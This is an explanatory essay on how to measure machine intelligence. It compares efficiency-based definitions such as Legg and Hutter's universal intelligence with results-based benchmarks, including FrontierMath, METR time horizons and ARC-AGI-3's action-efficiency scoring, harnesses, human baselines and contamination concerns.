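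The formula does not penalize computation, so an agent could think for a second or a century before each move. Legg and Hutter say that adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence is "either superfluous, or wrong". If limited computing power is a fact of nature, every real agent is already subject to it. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that machines built with it were intelligent just because they used so much computation. Likewise, a rat that learned and solved problems as well as a person would not count as more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

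The rat example is a good argument against dividing ability by brain size or energy, but a weaker one against search efficiency. If the cost function counted only moves, a rat and a person who needed the same number of moves would have the same K.

The formula does penalize slow learning. Suppose the right action earns a half on the first step, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third and so on. An agent that needs three steps to find this action loses seven-eighths of the total reward. In this respect, universal intelligence is closer to skill-acquisition efficiency than it first appears, although it does not penalize built-in knowledge.

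A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. Before each move, it considers every environment that fits what has happened so far, and every way the future might go in each of them. This is the exhaustive search that Newell and Simon thought intelligence had to avoid, so the two traditions disagree about what a perfect mind would do. No computer could run AIXI, and nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, for the same reason that nobody can calculate Chollet's measure. Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on a random sample of environments instead. Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, a task they describe as not straightforward.

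The two sides may be talking about different things. Chen recalls that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap found a similar confusion among experts on probability, some of whom meant how well evidence supports a claim while others meant how often something happens in the long run. In the same way, one side may use "intelligence" to mean what a machine can achieve and the other to mean how efficiently it does so, although Chen hopes for a single definition that covers both people and machines.

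### What machines had achieved by late 2026

People who judge machines by results rely on a small number of tests. One is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent fourteen months later.

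The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) and found that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 but only about 21 percent for GPT-6 Astra, even though GPT-6 Astra solved nearly every problem in Tier 4.

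Machines can therefore fare quite badly when judged by results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities.

The most impressive results are solutions to problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. In November, OpenAI's AI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path along the edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron, a solid with flat faces (Sophie Huiberts, *The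 poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, 2026). Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof, verified the disproof.

If a model finds a solution that nobody had found before, it can't have memorized it, though it may have studied thousands of related proofs, as mathematicians do. Such results largely avoid the concern that the model practised for the test.

Proofs also show why the length of a search can be irrelevant. A proof is valid whether its author tried one approach or a billion, and other people can check it without repeating the search. After that one search, mathematicians can use the theorem forever. Someone who guesses the code to the four-dial lock after a long night may be no better at opening the next lock, but a proof has value even if the machine that found it never proves anything else.

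Solving a hard problem at all also implies that the solver avoided an enormous amount of search. Suppose a proof has 2,000 symbols, each from an alphabet of 50, and only one such text works. Blind search would take about 10³³⁹⁸ tries. A machine that tried 10²⁰ texts would have a K of about 3,378, and a machine that needed a million times as many would still have a K of about 3,372. Success shows that both did far better than chance, but the difference of 6 still matters for comparing their efficiency.

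### Human hours as a scale of difficulty

Scores of 41 percent on one test and 98 percent on another don't show how hard a problem a machine can solve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, puts tasks on a common scale by measuring how long they take people, a method explained in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled professionals, mostly in software, machine learning or security, do each task as fast as they can, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. A model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

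Suppose the odds of success halve whenever the time a human needs for a task doubles. A model with a 50 percent horizon of two hours would then succeed on 67 percent of one-hour tasks and 33 percent of four-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon would be 30 minutes.

METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, so a model that finishes a two-hour task in five minutes gets the same credit as one that takes much longer. METR notes that models are typically several times faster than people on tasks the models complete, partly because they take fewer actions, but it doesn't report exact times because these vary with the company that runs the model. It limits how long a model can work and checks that the limit was generous enough. The time horizon is therefore much closer to a power test than a speed test, and it uses people's times to rank the items from easy to hard.

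By May 2026, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours because it had too few tasks that long. Its next round of measurements, presented on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

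The trend is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual differences between people, would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in its own curve fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent.

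A horizon twice as long also doesn't mean twice the ability, because time horizons, like reaction times, don't measure ability in equal units. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute ones, but that difficulty rose steadily above 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

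Real work may be harder than the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates on METR's scale with OpenAI's and Google's figures on their internal use of AI. At 80 percent success, the estimated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the estimates from another index of AI capability, so the gap may partly reflect that conversion. But one would expect a gap in this direction, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, and METR compares its human times to those of a new employee or a freelancer who doesn't know the project.

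### What a larger budget buys

Defenders of efficiency reply that a score means little unless we know how much computation was used to achieve it. The same model can score higher by reasoning for longer, trying again or dividing the work among parallel copies.

Reasoning makes a large difference. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on tasks it had to answer without writing out its reasoning first, and put its 50 percent horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. A 40-hour working week is 60 to 160 times as long. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the two figures come from different sets of tasks and Astra solved nearly all the tasks in the no-reasoning test. Even so, anyone who asks how hard a problem Astra can solve needs to specify how much it may write before it answers.

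Repeated attempts can have a similar effect. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, so the chance of at least one success is 65 percent. With 44 attempts, it is 99 percent.

Making many attempts helps only if someone can recognize the right answer. Lean can check a proof, so a model that submits ten attempts only has to be right once. If one of ten answers is right but nobody can tell which, choosing at random gives a 10 percent chance of picking it.

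Ten copies of the model working in parallel reach a 65 percent success rate in the time of a single attempt. One copy that tries up to ten times, stopping when it succeeds, makes 6.5 attempts on average, so it costs about a third less but can take ten times as long. A time limit would therefore favour the parallel copies and a spending limit would favour the single one, although every copy is equally able.

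The attempts may also not be independent. A model that always solves one problem in ten and never the other nine also averages 10 percent, but trying again doesn't help it. Real models seem to fall in between. On METR's tasks of about 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

K would differ by one unit between a model that solves a problem on its first attempt and one that needs ten attempts on average. A benchmark that allowed enough attempts would mark the problem as solved for both. People who care only about results can accept this, because someone who wants the problem solved can compare what it would cost with each model.

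But paying more doesn't always bring better results. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to forecast the training of other AI models. The forecasting model sees the first fifth of a training curve, such as one showing falling error, and predicts the rest. A skill score of 0 means the forecast was no better than assuming the curve would stay flat, and 1 means it was perfect.

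Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made these forecasts both in a single call, where they read everything in one prompt and answered once, and as agents that could open files, run code and, in one version, search the literature. The agents cost about 2 to 18 times as much as a single call, but their skill was at most 0.11 higher, a gain Claude Opus 5 made with search on one of three kinds of training run. GPT-5.6 Sol gained nothing from working as an agent, but its errors fell by 39 percent when it was shown the complete curves of three related runs. The models lacked relevant evidence, which extra work on the same material couldn't supply. They also couldn't check a forecast before the run ended, so they couldn't make several and keep the right one.

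A larger experiment also found that resource use was a poor guide to success. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks. All six used the same language model and could run 100 experiments per attempt. Neither the amount of text they processed nor their running time was significantly related to how well they did. An agent that kept every change that helped did almost as well as one with an elaborate search strategy. But because every agent had the same limit on experiments, the study can't show how much a higher limit would have helped.

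Extra attempts are least useful for work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. No program can reliably pick the best of a hundred test designs, so an expert still has to read them.

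### Right once or right every time

A result can also mean either the best a machine can do or what it does reliably. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of each question, they averaged 86 percent. For comparison, a solver with a 97 percent chance of being right on each independent try would get five in a row right 86 percent of the time.

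Of the wrong answers, 73 percent involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than it did on text. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and don't show its worst. Which of the two matters depends on the job. A mathematician who needs one proof can ignore every failed attempt, but an office that uses a 97 percent accurate model to fill in a thousand forms will have to find and correct about thirty bad ones.

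## Counting actions instead of seconds: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, counts every move to measure action efficiency, which is how few moves a solver needs in an unfamiliar environment compared with people. Counting moves brings it closer to measuring search efficiency than the other benchmarks discussed so far, because a count of proofs found or forms filled in correctly doesn't show how many wrong moves a machine made along the way.

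### A game without instructions

The benchmark consists of 135 small video games, which the designers call environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. Nothing happens on the screen until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) describes one game, ls20, in which the player moves through a maze. Stepping on a switch changes a symbol elsewhere on the screen, and the player has to notice the change and work out what it is for.

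Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and shows how the game works, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. As in the earlier ARC tests, the designers assume only Core Knowledge and avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the paper that introduced the test, they also check that the games differ. Two games are probably too similar if a single program could solve both and be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

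Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation uses 55 others to test companies' models and keeps the last 55 for its annual contest.

Before accepting a level, the designers estimate how often a random player would win it. Their software tries moves, records which state each one leads to, and uses the resulting map to calculate the chance of a random win. A random player should win a level no more than once in 10,000 runs. The designers allow a higher rate on first levels. For example, a random player wins the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 runs.

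This random player is close to the blind searcher in the definition of K. Someone who wins such a level on the first run, in about as many moves as a random run lasts, would therefore have a K of at least 4. But the designers use the random player only to reject levels that are too easy, and they score machines by comparing them with people.

### Twice the actions, a quarter of the credit

About ten members of the public tried each game for the first time, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them completed it. For each level, they rank the people who finished it by the number of actions they took. The human baseline is the middle person's count, or the higher of the two middle counts if the number of people is even. An action is anything that changes the state of the game. A machine's score for a level it completes is:

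level score = (human baseline ÷ machine's actions)²

A machine that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25 percent on a level, and one that takes five times as many scores 4 percent. The testers stop a machine when it reaches five times that baseline, so the lowest score for finishing a level is about 4 percent. An unfinished level scores zero.

A machine that beats the baseline can score more than 100 percent on a level. The paper's formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132 percent, while ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* caps the level score itself at 115 percent. The difference rarely matters because the overall score for a game cannot exceed 100 percent.

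Level 1 has a weight of one, level 2 a weight of two, and so on. Suppose a game has five levels, so the weights total 15. One machine finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as people do, and scores 25 percent. Another matches people on the first three levels but never finishes the fourth, so it scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15, or 40 percent. The first machine would rank higher on a power test because it solved the hardest levels.

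The designers square the ratio because a machine that needed twice as many actions would otherwise get half the credit, which they consider too generous. They give later levels more weight because luck plays a larger part in the early ones. They also score each level separately because levels differ in length. In one game the sixth level takes about 50 actions and the first takes fewer than five, so the short levels would barely affect a combined total.

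At first, the baseline was the second-best player's count. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make that count impossible to match, however well someone played afterwards. The designers switched to the median player. They also raised the cap on each level from 100 to 115 percent, so that one weak level would not spoil an otherwise excellent game. Together, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

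### People in place of blind search

The level score is closely related to K. As with two people working on the same lock, blind search cancels out when we compare a machine with a person on the same level:

machine's K − person's K = log₁₀(person's actions ÷ machine's actions)

Below the cap, the level score is therefore 10 to the power of twice this difference. A machine that needs twice as many actions has a K 0.30 lower, so its score is 10^(−0.60), or 25 percent.

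Because blind search cancels out, the score avoids the guesswork that led the flatworm's K to range from 1 to 38. Unlike K, it also gives a clear result when a solver gives up. If the mazes that Ana, Ben and Carla solved were levels of a game, Ana would gain nothing from her speed, Ben would do best on the first page, and only Carla would earn anything for the last maze. However, the score depends on human abilities, a dependence Chis-Ciure and Levin wanted to avoid, and it can't show which of two games is harder.

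Action efficiency also has something in common with Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency, because each action gives the player new information. ARC Prize describes it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as a measure of how much experience with an environment a solver needed. Unlike Chollet's formula, action efficiency does not account for what the solver knew beforehand.

### From half a percent to a hundred

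When the test came out, the best model was Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40 percent, GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 percent and Grok 4.20 scored 0.10 percent. Less than eight months later, a model scored 100 percent. These are some of the steps in between, mostly from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
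| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

Some other recent models still do badly. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Evidently a model can do well on puzzles that show all the evidence at once and still do badly in a game where it has to find the evidence itself.

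GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. On a level where it needs half as many actions as the baseline, its K is 0.3 higher than the person's. The caps keep almost all of this advantage out of the benchmark score.

ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. The designers had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after machines could finish the games. If this finding is typical, counting completed levels would rank the leading models in much the same order as the efficiency score does, and the more complex scoring adds less than the designers hoped.

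The run in which Astra scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human testers about $12.78 per game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed, so Astra cost about 27 times as much, excluding the bonuses. ARC Prize also priced the energy a person's brain uses during a game at 0.067 cents. Astra cost half a million times that amount, but the comparison is unequal because the price of using a model covers much more than electricity.

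### What a harness adds

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that controls what the model sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the 25 public games, then tested the harnesses on all 25. A harness from Duke University let the model write programs to search through its past moves. This harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of the game tr87, but on another game, bp35, the model scored 0.0 percent with or without it.

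The three games the researchers worked with did not include tr87, so the example seems to show that a harness can transfer very well to one new game and fail completely on another. The designers conclude instead that a hand-built harness helps on games its makers have seen and doesn't carry over to new ones. The harness may have failed on bp35 simply because that game is harder. Six of 12 people completed tr87, but only two of 14 completed bp35.

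The designers have a better argument for keeping such harnesses out of the official scores. They want to measure the model's intelligence, and a harness full of strategies for these games contains some of its programmers' intelligence. They released a harness that scores 100 percent on every public game by replaying people's moves.

It is less clear how to treat more general aids such as memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarize old material, its score on the public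 games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now reports two kinds of result. In its standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, called the Provider Adapter, it can use its own company's system for keeping and summarizing its reasoning. These are some of the results for GPT-6 Astra:

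| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |

ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the difference between 98.6 and 99.9 percent may be chance. The gap between the two harnesses is much larger. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that with the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best result in the standard harness. Many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 percent in that same harness, which is still a large improvement.

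Chollet's distinction seems sensible, because people can remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and a test that erased their thoughts after every move would not show how well they learn. The adapter's score is more relevant to a practical user, while the standard harness measures how well a model can select what to write down.

Banwait instead thinks the main obstacle is the format in which models receive the game. People see a picture, whereas the official harness gives models text, with a full screen written as 4,096 numbers. In Banwait's experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro received only the numbers and had not finished the first level of ls20 after more than 200 actions. With a picture it needed 12 to 24 actions, and when it also had a description of the layout and could run code, it needed six. The human baseline is about ten. This contradicts the designers, who took the Duke result as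 proof that seeing the game was not what held models back.

The experiment used one trial per format on a single level, so it is weak evidence. Banwait also built an agent that calculates the layout of each screen and describes it to a freely available model. On the public games, adding this description raised the agent's efficiency score only from 59.4 to 63.5 percent, which suggests that perception was not its main problem. In the annual contest, where entries have nine hours on one graphics processor and no internet access, the agent scored 16.53, compared with 1.21 for the winner of the first stage. The agent's other features may account for much of this large improvement.

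### Is thinking really free?

ARC-AGI-3 does not count a machine's time or reasoning as actions. Banwait notes that this favours long calculation over trial and error. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict where patrols would go.

Suppose a level takes 12 actions, with four choices for each, so there are 4¹², or about 17 million, possible sequences. A machine that has learned the rules could simulate every sequence internally, then play the one that wins. It would score at least 100 percent if people also needed 12 actions. Its K would be about 6 or 7, depending on how the blind searcher restarts, if the cost function counted only actions in the game. Counting simulated moves as well would bring K close to 0, because the machine found the answer by blind search.

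To simulate the game, though, the machine first has to discover the rules, and each action it takes to do so lowers its score. Discovering the rules is much of what the benchmark is meant to test. The designers also want to penalize actions because in the real world they can be dangerous or use up resources. And they need something they can count in the same way for people and machines, which they can't do with the moves a person imagines. Action efficiency is therefore a better measure of how much a solver has to try out in the world than of how much it searches in its head, which it measures poorly.

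The foundation reports the price separately, which makes some of this hidden work visible. With the adapter, Astra's cost fell with each increase in reasoning effort, from $23,457 at no effort to $17,332 at maximum effort. This is probably because the model needed fewer turns, though ARC Prize doesn't give a reason. A rule that penalized every token of reasoning equally might therefore discourage thinking that saves work later.

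### Which people?

The foundation says that people can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two people completed each one. In its data for the public games, people completed only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. OpenAI estimates from similar records that the average tester would score 48 percent. The pseudonymous critic momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, reads the graphs as implying between 40 and 80 percent. If OpenAI's estimate is right, a model that scored 50 percent would already do about as well as the average tester.

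The baseline includes only people who finished the level, so on hard levels it reflects only the strongest players. On bp35, just two people finished the ninth and last level, and the slower of the two sets the baseline. That level carries 9 of the game's 45 points of weight, or a fifth of its score. A different pair of players could change the baseline considerably. The average over 55 games is less affected, because some baselines will be too strict and others too lenient, but the score for a single game is unreliable.

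momom2 also objects that squaring the ratio is arbitrary. Squaring doesn't change which of two machines does better on one level, but it can change which does better overall. Suppose one machine matches people throughout one game and needs five times as many actions throughout another, while a second machine needs one and a half times as many in both. Without the square, they would average 60 and 67 percent. With it, they average 52 and 44 percent, so the order is reversed. The designers' argument for penalizing inefficiency explains why the penalty should be steep, but not why the exponent should be exactly two.

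Time pressure may also have affected the human baseline, even though the scoring ignores time. The testers were paid for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed, and the organizers prompted them to finish after about 20 minutes on one game. This gave them a reason to play quickly, even if stopping to think would have saved actions. The students in Gonthier's study changed how they worked on Raven's matrices under a time limit, even though almost none of them needed all the time allowed, and something similar could have happened here. If hurrying made people waste actions, the baseline is easier for machines to beat.

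People may also benefit from having played other video games. The designers avoid copying existing games, but ls20 gives the player three lives, a convention that someone who has never played a video game might not recognize. This experience could reduce the number of actions people need, making them seem to learn more efficiently than they do. Language models are also trained on a lot of text about games, so it isn't clear whether people or models benefit more. Comparing regular players with people who seldom play would show how much the human baseline depends on gaming experience.

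### Did the models practise again?

As with the earlier tests, companies could have trained their models on similar puzzles. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent about four months after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic may have used that time to train it on games of this kind, though there is no proof. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. This could mean that its improvement on ARC-AGI-3 was partly specific to that benchmark, but one other test isn't enough to show this.

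The designers tried to make practice less useful by keeping 110 games unpublished and making them unlike the public ones. The paper describes the unpublished games as much harder than the public ones, but the foundation's current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the set it uses to test companies' models. A high score on that set is therefore weaker evidence than the paper suggests that a model can handle harder, unfamiliar games.

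Even so, a model can't pass by remembering the solution to a game it has never seen. Astra's notes on the games described objects, rules and plans in a compact shorthand that it made up as it played. The foundation regards Astra's results as real progress but doesn't claim that they amount to human-level general intelligence. Every game has fixed rules and a definite way to win, so the benchmark leaves out problems in which the rules change or the solver has to decide what counts as success.
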